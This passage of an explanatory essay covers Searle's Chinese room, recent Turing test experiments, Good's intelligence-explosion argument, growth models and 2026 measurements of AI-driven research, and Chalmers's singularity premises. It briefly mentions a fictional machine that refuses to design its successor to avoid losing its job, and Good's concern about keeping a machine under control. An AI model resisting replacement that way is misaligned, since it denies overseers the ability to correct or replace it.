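These results have little bearing on her warning about words, which she took from McDermott. Developers now say that their models "reason" or "think" before answering, and a high score does not show whether those words are accurate. McDermott's test, which is to describe the procedure without the flattering name and see what the evidence supports, still applies. A reader could learn what a hand-written program was doing by following its code, but a large network's code specifies only how to multiply and add its billions of values, so researchers have to infer from experiments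 what the network is doing.

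## Searle's definition of strong AI

McDermott had warned that calling a procedure UNDERSTAND does not make it understand anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) made the much stronger claim that running a program is never enough to make a computer understand, even if its answers are as good as a person's.

Searle distinguished two views of AI. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because psychologists who write a theory as a program have to state it exactly and can then test it. Searle had no objection to weak AI. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and the program also explains how people understand. Simon's 1957 prediction that psychologists would write their theories as programs requires only weak AI. But Searle reports that Newell and Simon also claimed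 that computers understand in exactly the same sense as people.

### The Chinese room

Searle took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he did not eat it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

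Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing such a program's work by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, whose symbols he can tell apart only by their shapes.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions and his replies answers. They call the rules a program. He knows none of this.
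5. Eventually he and the programmers become so good at their work that his answers look just like a native speaker's.

He also answers questions about stories in English, and people outside find both sets of answers equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, Searle concluded that it does not understand Chinese either. He thought this also undermined the claim that the program explains human understanding, because the program can run without any understanding.

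### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

Searle presented the example to AI researchers, who disagreed about what was wrong with it. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

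This answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, no system within him does. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) points out that this does not follow, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle considered whether the man's head might contain two systems, one for each language. He objected that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether the Chinese system knows only this is what the two sides disagree about. The systems reply also has a gap, since its supporters cannot say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes.

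In the robot reply, the computer controls a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for. Searle first noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he cannot tell which, and he understands no more than before. The idea behind the reply has survived. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The learner eventually needs to link a word to something other than a word.

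The brain-simulator reply is harder to answer. If a program copies the activity in a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, anyone who denies that the computer understands Chinese must explain why the speaker does. Searle responded by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to one in the brain. Chinese answers come out at the end, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce mental states. He did not say which physical properties give the brain this power, so his answer gives engineers only a very general idea of what is missing.

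### Where the disagreement rests

Searle believed that machines can think, because he considered people to be thinking machines. He held that a manufactured machine could think too, perhaps with a different chemistry, as long as it had the same causal powers as a brain to produce mental states. He argued that simulating thinking on a computer does not by itself produce thought, just as simulating photosynthesis produces no sugar.

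Some simulations produce the real thing. A phone app that simulates a pocket calculator gives real sums, but a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. The dispute is about whether understanding is more like the sums or the rain. If understanding consists in handling information in the right way, the right program is enough to produce it, but if it depends on particular physical processes, a program can at most imitate it.

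The Chinese room cannot settle this by itself, because it relies on the reader's intuition that nothing in the room understands. Armstrong and colleagues list the thought experiment's assumptions, including that the room preserves everything relevant about the program. One reason to doubt the intuition is the size of the calculation. GPT-3 performs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to produce one. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a process that long. This weakens Searle's argument, but it does not show that a large enough calculation understands anything.

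Nguyen notes that people use different criteria for understanding: competent behaviour, the organisation of a system's internal states, or a connection between its symbols and the world. He thinks disputes about current AI systems often come from these differences more than from disagreement about evidence. Searle used a further criterion, requiring that understanding have the right physical causes. People who use different criteria can therefore agree on every result from a language model and still disagree about whether it understands.

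### Performance without a mind

Searle gave the man in the room perfect answers from the start, so even if his argument is right, machines could do all human work. There are four combinations of performing like a person and having a mind:

| Performs like a person? | Has a mind? | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Other people | They act as we do and have brains like ours |
| Yes | No | A perfect conversation program, if Searle is right | Tests can show the performance; only a philosophical argument supports the absence of a mind |
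| No | Yes | Dogs and monkeys | Mental states make sense of their behaviour, and their bodies resemble ours |
| No | No | A thermostat | Its mechanism explains everything it does |

Searle quotes McCarthy as writing that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replies that a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats cannot explain what makes minds special.

Behaviour and biology both give us reason to think that people and animals have minds. A computer can behave like a person without having anything like a person's body, so it offers only the first kind of evidence. Searle admitted that he would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a human being and he knew nothing else about it, but he would change his view if he learned that a program fully explained its behaviour. Someone who thinks that the right program is enough for a mind would have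 no reason to change their view on learning this.

### Predictions from the Chinese room

Armstrong and colleagues tried to extract testable predictions from the intuitions behind Searle's paper, though he made none himself. They proposed three:

- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and grasping their meaning may help people design better AI.
- Supporters of symbolic AI are wrong to credit their programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed.
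- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functional properties, other things being equal.

In 2014 they judged that the first two had come true, because researchers had moved away from symbolic AI, and that it was too early to judge the third.

The move away from symbolic AI is good evidence that the approach was inadequate, but it does not show that philosophy helped, because faster chips and more data explain much of the later progress. The move also does not support Searle's argument, which applies to every program, including a trained neural network on a digital computer. If he is right, the networks that overtook symbolic AI do not understand anything either, so a lack of understanding cannot explain why symbolic AI fell behind.

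For the third prediction, Armstrong and colleagues imagined two teams competing to pass the Turing test. One uses standard programming on a computer, and the other builds its machine from brain-like parts. On Searle's view, only the second team's machine might understand. Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that simulating understanding is harder without having it, which makes the second team more likely to win. Searle did not need this assumption. In his example, a program simulates understanding perfectly, so he could still be right if the first team won.

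### The Turing test experiments

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) have since shown, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, that programs can pass the test. In their experiments, which began in 2025, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After up to five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each was assigned four rounds as interrogator and four as the person being questioned, which gave 1,023 usable games.

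Some of the language models had only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to act as a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows handwritten rules. They later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants from Prolific. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5. The table shows how often interrogators took the AI system for the person.

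| AI system | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A system passes if interrogators cannot pick out the person more often than they would by guessing, so it must win about half its games or more. All three models with a persona passed. Jones and Bergen argue that needing a persona does not undermine the result because every AI system needs some instructions. That seems fair, although people worked out how to seem human and put this in the models' instructions.

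The games are weak evidence of human-level AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one thought it was too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and does not directly measure its intelligence.

The result is even weaker evidence about minds. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to spot the AI system. Jones and Bergen suggest that such experiences may be easy to imitate because the models' training data contain so much writing about them. A model could therefore describe being in love convincingly whether or not it had ever felt anything. Searle had already said that two systems could both pass the test even if only one of them understood.

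Whether the experiments support the prediction about brain-like components depends on what "component" means. If it means a physical part, the experiments are evidence against the prediction, because the models that passed were programs running on digital chips. That evidence is weak, since no team with brain-like hardware seems to have had comparable money or data.

Searle's view implies that a component must be physical, since he used the water pipes to argue that copying the pattern of a brain's activity is not enough. On that reading, trained networks are modest evidence against the prediction. If a component can instead be part of a program, the experiments seem to support the prediction, because the successful models were neural networks, whose units loosely resemble neurons, and they beat ELIZA's handwritten rules. But the comparison was hardly fair, since ELIZA is a small program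 from the 1960s, and GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA.

### How the meaning of "strong AI" changed

Some writers have kept Searle's meaning. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) uses "strong AI" for systems that genuinely understand and "weak AI" for simulations that help people study the mind. Others cite him for a different distinction. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) credits him with dividing AI into "strong" AI, which is general-purpose, and "weak" AI, which does a narrow job such as sorting pictures. It then quotes his definition, which does not mention the range of tasks a system can do.

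The meaning of "weak AI" has also changed. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes it as the project of building machines that appear to think, whereas Searle used the term for a way of studying how people think. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) shows how mixed the terms have become. Its sample of definitions of AGI and related ideas includes Searle's thesis about minds, a standard based on the tasks people do for pay, and an account that requires strong AI to be conscious.

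Because "strong AI" can mean either a machine with a mind or a machine that can do all human work, readers may draw two bad inferences. Someone who reads that Searle refuted strong AI may conclude that machines will never do all human work, an inference Vinge came close to making in 1993. Someone else may see a machine do all human work and conclude that it must have a mind.

Suppose a company announces that it has built strong AI, and its system does everything an accountant does. An employer considering buying it needs to know its error rate and price. Those figures don't show whether the system has experiences, which someone would need to know to decide whether deleting it would be wrong.

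## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the conditions for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is good enough at designing machines. It does not depend on whether a machine could feel pain, a question Good also wondered about. He made the argument several times between 1959 and 1970, and the less famous versions contain assumptions that the famous one leaves out.

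### How the argument developed

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture he had given to IBM researchers, Good (1959) imagined a machine that cost perhaps $100 million and could design an even better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology and people no longer needing to work.

Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was close to a "critical size", a term from nuclear physics for the amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. People would then go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He welcomed AI research on ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. AI programs have since become useful for translation and many other tasks without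 setting off an intelligence explosion. This counts against his assumption about usefulness, but an explosion could still start later.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers might build an ultraintelligent machine. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who solved it could probably build one with the intelligence of a human baby, at many times the expense, and a "small percentage increase in cost" would then be enough to build one with the intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

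Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that most people quote. It takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
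5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

By definition, the machine is a better designer than any person. It could almost certainly design something better than itself, since worse designers produced it. One weakness of this argument is that large teams design computers, and a machine that outdoes every individual might not outdo a laboratory of a thousand people. Good could have answered that "far surpass" in his definition leaves a wide margin, or that the machine's owners could build several.

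The larger gap in Good's argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better one may improve on itself only slightly, or take decades to do it, and the next improvement may be harder still. An explosion requires rapid, continuing gains, and nothing in Good's definition guarantees that they would be rapid or continue.

Good seems to have filled this gap with assumptions about cost. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. If a little extra spending always buys a lot of extra intelligence, each generation of machines can be much better than the last.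 But if each gain costs more than the one before, better designers may only just keep up with the rising difficulty.

Good considered some obstacles to an intelligence explosion. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good suggested letting such a machine improve itself gradually with new equipment. In 1962 he also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as some businesses are too large to run well. He thought there was probably no ceiling, but that if there were one, the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred human geniuses.

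One of the editors of the 1962 book wrote in a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. This came closer to the real difficulty. The editor's example was psychical research, but designing better machines could be another.

### Good's changing dates

Good attached a date to each version. He gave the last in 1970, when he wrote in *Some future social repercussions of computers* that he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

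| Year | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | About 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, with a range of 1984 to 2004 |

In 1959 Good gave the estimate as 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. He probably meant much the same machine by "really useful" as by "ultraintelligent", though the first sounds like a much lower standard, because he expected a mechanical brain to become useful only when it was on the verge of an intelligence explosion.

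The 1959 estimate also applied only if someone built the brain within 100 years, which Good thought more likely than not. If nobody has built one by 2059, the condition will have failed and the 20-year estimate will never have been tested. If today's AI systems count as really useful artificial brains, the condition has been met, but they arrived decades after the end of his range.

The other dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. In 1965 Good said only that one would "more probable than not" be built by the end of the century, so that failure alone does not prove his probability wrong. But all four estimates he gave over eleven years were too early. He based them all on the same belief about how hard the problem was, so they are not four independent failures.

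His guess about the design was much better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn from reward and punishment much as a child does, and to be good with ordinary language. Most AI researchers of the time preferred handwritten rules, which learned networks later overtook. His suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by miniature radio was less accurate.

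### A growth model

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the central issue in Good's thesis as one of returns: how much a machine gains by putting its intelligence back into improving itself. A simple equation makes it possible to compare different returns:

dI/dt = cIᵏ

Here I is the intelligence of the best machine, on a scale where the first machine has the value 1, and t is time in years. The derivative dI/dt is the speed at which I rises. The constant c sets the speed at the start, so if c = 0.1 a year, the first machine is improving at 10% a year. The exponent k measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. When intelligence doubles, the speed quadruples if k = 2, doubles if k = 1, and is multiplied by only about 1.4 if k = 0.5.

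With I = 1 at the start and c = 0.1, the solutions are I = 1/(1 − 0.1t) for k = 2, I = e^(0.1t) for k = 1, and I = (1 + 0.05t)² for k = 0.5.

| Year | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | Infinite | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 20 | – | 7.4 | 4 |

With k = 2, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, as in Chalmers's example of ever faster computers. This is physically impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before year 10. With k = 1, every doubling takes about seven years. With k = 0.5, the first takes about eight years, the second twelve, and the third seventeen.

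The machines keep designing better machines in every column, as Good said they would, but only the first column looks like an explosion. Measurements over the first year would not show which column applies, because the three values still differ by less than 1% at the end of it.

A k slightly above 1 makes little difference for a long time. If k = 1.1, the equation doesn't give infinite intelligence until year 100. At year 20 the value is 9.3, compared with 7.4 for k = 1.

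Improvement can also level off. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but the total improvement is a factor of 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which approaches about 1.21. No machine in the series will be 22% better than the first, however many generations engineers build and however quickly they build them.

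### What is supposed to explode

The equation does not specify what I measures. In the 1962 version, Good wrote of an explosive development in science, and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. In the 1965 version, he wrote instead of an explosion of intelligence. Machines might become much more intelligent while science sped up only a little, for instance if most experiments still took months.

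"Explosion" can also describe different kinds of growth. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account paying 1% interest, which grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich. With a large enough c, though, growth at k = 1 could easily be explosive in Good's 1962 sense. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips.

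The value of k in the growth equation also depends on the scale used to measure capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on it than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so the same 16 points become a nearly nine-million-fold increase. Steady growth in points is exponential growth on their scale, so k would be 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second for the same machines.

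A forecaster can avoid this problem by measuring something with natural units, such as algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time for a model at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers can determine whether training time is falling faster and faster, but that is a much narrower question than whether machines will far surpass human intelligence.

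Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also measures capability by cost, tracking how cheaply AI can complete each of a fixed set of tasks to the same standard. He calls this a local measure of research capability and does not claim that it measures intelligence in general.

### Feedback in AI research

The exponent k is what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If I rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about k%. In the basic model of AI research that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency affects its own speed of improvement in two ways, and these effects add up to something like k.

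Past discoveries may directly help new ones by providing tools for further work, or hinder them by using up the easy ideas. The elasticity of this direct effect is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research. Past discoveries also have an effect through AI itself, because better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems help researchers find still better algorithms. The strength of this second effect is the product of the elasticities at each step.

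As a hypothetical example, suppose the direct elasticity is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up discovery by 0.2%. The effect through AI is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the total is 0.9. Without more staff or chips, progress would gradually slow, even though AI was contributing a great deal. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.2 rose to 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up by itself.

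Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion leaves out a condition. Cunningham and colleagues quote his claim and reply that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if one part of the process slows the rest. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* also describes diminishing returns as working against self-improvement.

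Burtsev expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa/σ

In this formula, a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and the other steps needed to produce a new system, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small gain leads to a larger one in later generations of AI if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

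R can stay below 1 even when an AI is highly intelligent or improving rapidly. In Burtsev's basic model, a laboratory that hires more researchers and buys more chips improves its AI faster, but R stays the same. R can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, because the gains start small. A graph of test scores therefore cannot show by itself whether R is above 1.

The time needed to develop each new system also limits how fast an explosion can proceed. If R = 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 every six months, or 1.44 a year, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. An explosion could run its course in days, as is commonly pictured, only if the cycle became very short.

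R may also exceed 1 for a whole industry when it does not for any single company. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 at that laboratory and, if they publish their methods or hire each other's staff, 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's improvements would fade if it worked alone. With sharing, a gain of 1 at both leads to a further gain of 1.1 at each, and the process grows. Good did not consider this possibility because he imagined a single machine designing its successor.

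### How an acceleration could stop

An acceleration may not last once it starts. Burtsev gives an example in which capability, x, is 0 today and 1 at the limit of current methods, and σ = 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5. When capability is a third of the way to the limit, σ has risen to 3 and R has fallen to 1. Progress continues after that, but new gains no longer multiply. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away and restart the process.

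Progress can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a system, and AI can improve only the second. If the second becomes ten times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55. If it becomes 100 times more efficient, the total falls to 50.5. The total can't fall below 50 unless somebody improves the first process too. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and think AI will probably produce some.

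The same thing can happen to the research process. Programmers know it as Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a job limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at Anthropic, where AI produces most of the code, human review has become the bottleneck. Experiments could be another, because even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products and the rest for experiments.

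Good's critics can't assume that these bottlenecks will last. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, so business growth could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not. But this growth takes time and might run into limits on electricity or the size of the economy. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

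An acceleration could also stay limited to a narrow set of abilities, as Chalmers pointed out. AI might improve rapidly at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and making programs run faster, but barely improve at judging which research is worth doing. Progress in algorithms could then keep speeding itself up without producing Good's machine.

### Measurements from 2026

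Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI research already meets the condition. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research were both tripling each year, so the return to research was about 1. From Epoch's data, they estimated that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the capabilities index, and they assumed that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency adds the same. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On these estimates, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

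To estimate the actual gain per point, they used a survey in which Anthropic's own staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive. They assumed that AI had helped little or not at all in February 2025, 16 points earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. That is below the 15% they needed, and they thought the fourfold figure was very likely an overestimate.

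The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The first row of the table contains their figures, and each of the others changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 19% |
| Staff account for only a third of research inputs | 15% | 3% |

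None of these changes is far-fetched. Cunningham and colleagues list the tenfold rate among published estimates. They also say the benefit per point has been increasing, so an average over 16 points probably understates the latest value. The last row works in the other direction. In a 2024 estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and making those researchers four times as productive does not give them four times as many chips for experiments. If each input contributes in proportion to its cost, total research effort rises by only about 59%.

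The calculation gives some reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, but it is not conclusive. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other measurements also show AI contributing more to research without showing how much faster research is going. In METR's survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, a much smaller gain than Anthropic's staff reported. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI found the AI worth running, but the share could still be small if it started near zero.

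Cunningham and colleagues also cite two figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The first is that the number of lines of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This is a poor measure of research, because AI can easily write more code than a task needs. The second figure is more relevant because it compares decisions about AI research. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

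In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Yet its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

The two statements are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. To double its pace in this way, it would have to hand over half the work for Claude to do instantly. In practice, Claude takes some time over the work it leads, but it also helps with work that people lead, so the actual speedup could be smaller or larger than 1.35 times.

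The author Ramez Naam argued the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results are hard to reconcile with an explosion already in progress, but they would be less surprising near its beginning, when even k = 2 looks much like ordinary growth.

### Has self-improvement begun?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Whether this conflicts with the measurements depends on what he meant by the term, which METR found people using in at least three senses. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to the development of better AI, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to AI developing better AI entirely without people.

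Amodei's statement is clearly true in the weakest sense, since AI writes much of the code for new AI. If he meant growth faster than exponential, the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is evidence against his claim. Full automation had not happened at his own company, Anthropic, which reported that Claude led about a quarter of the work. The phrase "starting to happen" makes the statement even harder to test, because a process can remain in its early stages for years.

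Amodei's case for controlling the pace of AI development does not require an intelligence explosion in the stronger senses. Burtsev's model shows that progress can be very fast without feeding on itself, and fast progress gives governments and companies less time to prepare, whatever its cause.

Forecasters face the same ambiguity. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. A system that did this at the same speed and cost as human researchers would fulfil his forecast without accelerating progress. In forecasts of acceleration that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. These lower figures do not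 contradict Clark's, because they are for a different event.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public information on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, and asked the companies to publish it. They would also like to see an experiment in which some researchers get a more capable model than others, to compare how much they achieve. Repeating it with each new model would show whether the gain per point is still rising.

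## Chalmers's argument for the singularity and whether its terms are clear

The famous version of Good's argument leaves out its assumptions about how much each generation of machines improves on the last. In a 2010 article, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to make such assumptions explicit by breaking the argument into numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

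### Three levels and two time spans

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument runs:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
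2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that proviso.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

A defeater is something, such as a war or a ban on research, that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

Chalmers wrote that the exact time spans were not very important. He took "before long" to mean within centuries, "soon after" to mean within decades, and "before too long" to mean the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

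In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers gave a more specific timeline. He allowed until 2100 to simulate individual brain cells well, another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and one more for a body and its surroundings. On these conservative assumptions, human-level AI arrives by 2300. If each later step takes fifty years, superintelligence follows by 2400, a date nobody alive today will live to see.

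The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this rate would add only 90 points in 300 years, enough for people to reach the level of AI+ but not AI++. The time spans therefore matter more than he had suggested in 2010, because without them even slow growth could eventually make his conclusion true.

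### The case for each premise

Chalmers expects human-level AI mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts obey laws. He expects people to be able to emulate it, and the emulation would behave much like a person. That behavior would be enough for AI as he defines it, whatever Searle would say about the emulation's understanding. Progress in biology and computing gives some reason to expect a successful emulation eventually, but it is weak evidence about when.

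He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, two of the commentators, replied that our own existence doesn't show that it was easy for evolution to produce intelligence. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the people on that planet will still find that evolution produced them. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Chalmers accepted that these doubts made the argument from evolution secondary to the one from emulation.

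Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not obviously extendible, since parents can't produce a genius by getting better at it. Brain emulation may not be extendible either. But Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and engineers have since used it to make much of their progress in AI.

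This part of the argument has a gap. Chalmers writes that, by definition, extending such a method will yield AI+. But AI only has to match an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one. Engineers might easily extend a method far enough to build a machine slightly above average, then get stuck well below the best physicists. In 2012 he wrote that a small extension would be enough, which is true only if the gap between an average person and the most intelligent one is small.

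The last premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers gives a 100-fold increase as an example of what superintelligence might require. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 in the 49th generation. The table shows how the time needed depends on the gain per generation and the length of a generation.

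| Gain per generation | Generations for a 100-fold increase | At one generation a year | At four generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 12 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 49 | 49 years | 12 years |
| 1% | 463 | 463 years | 116 years |

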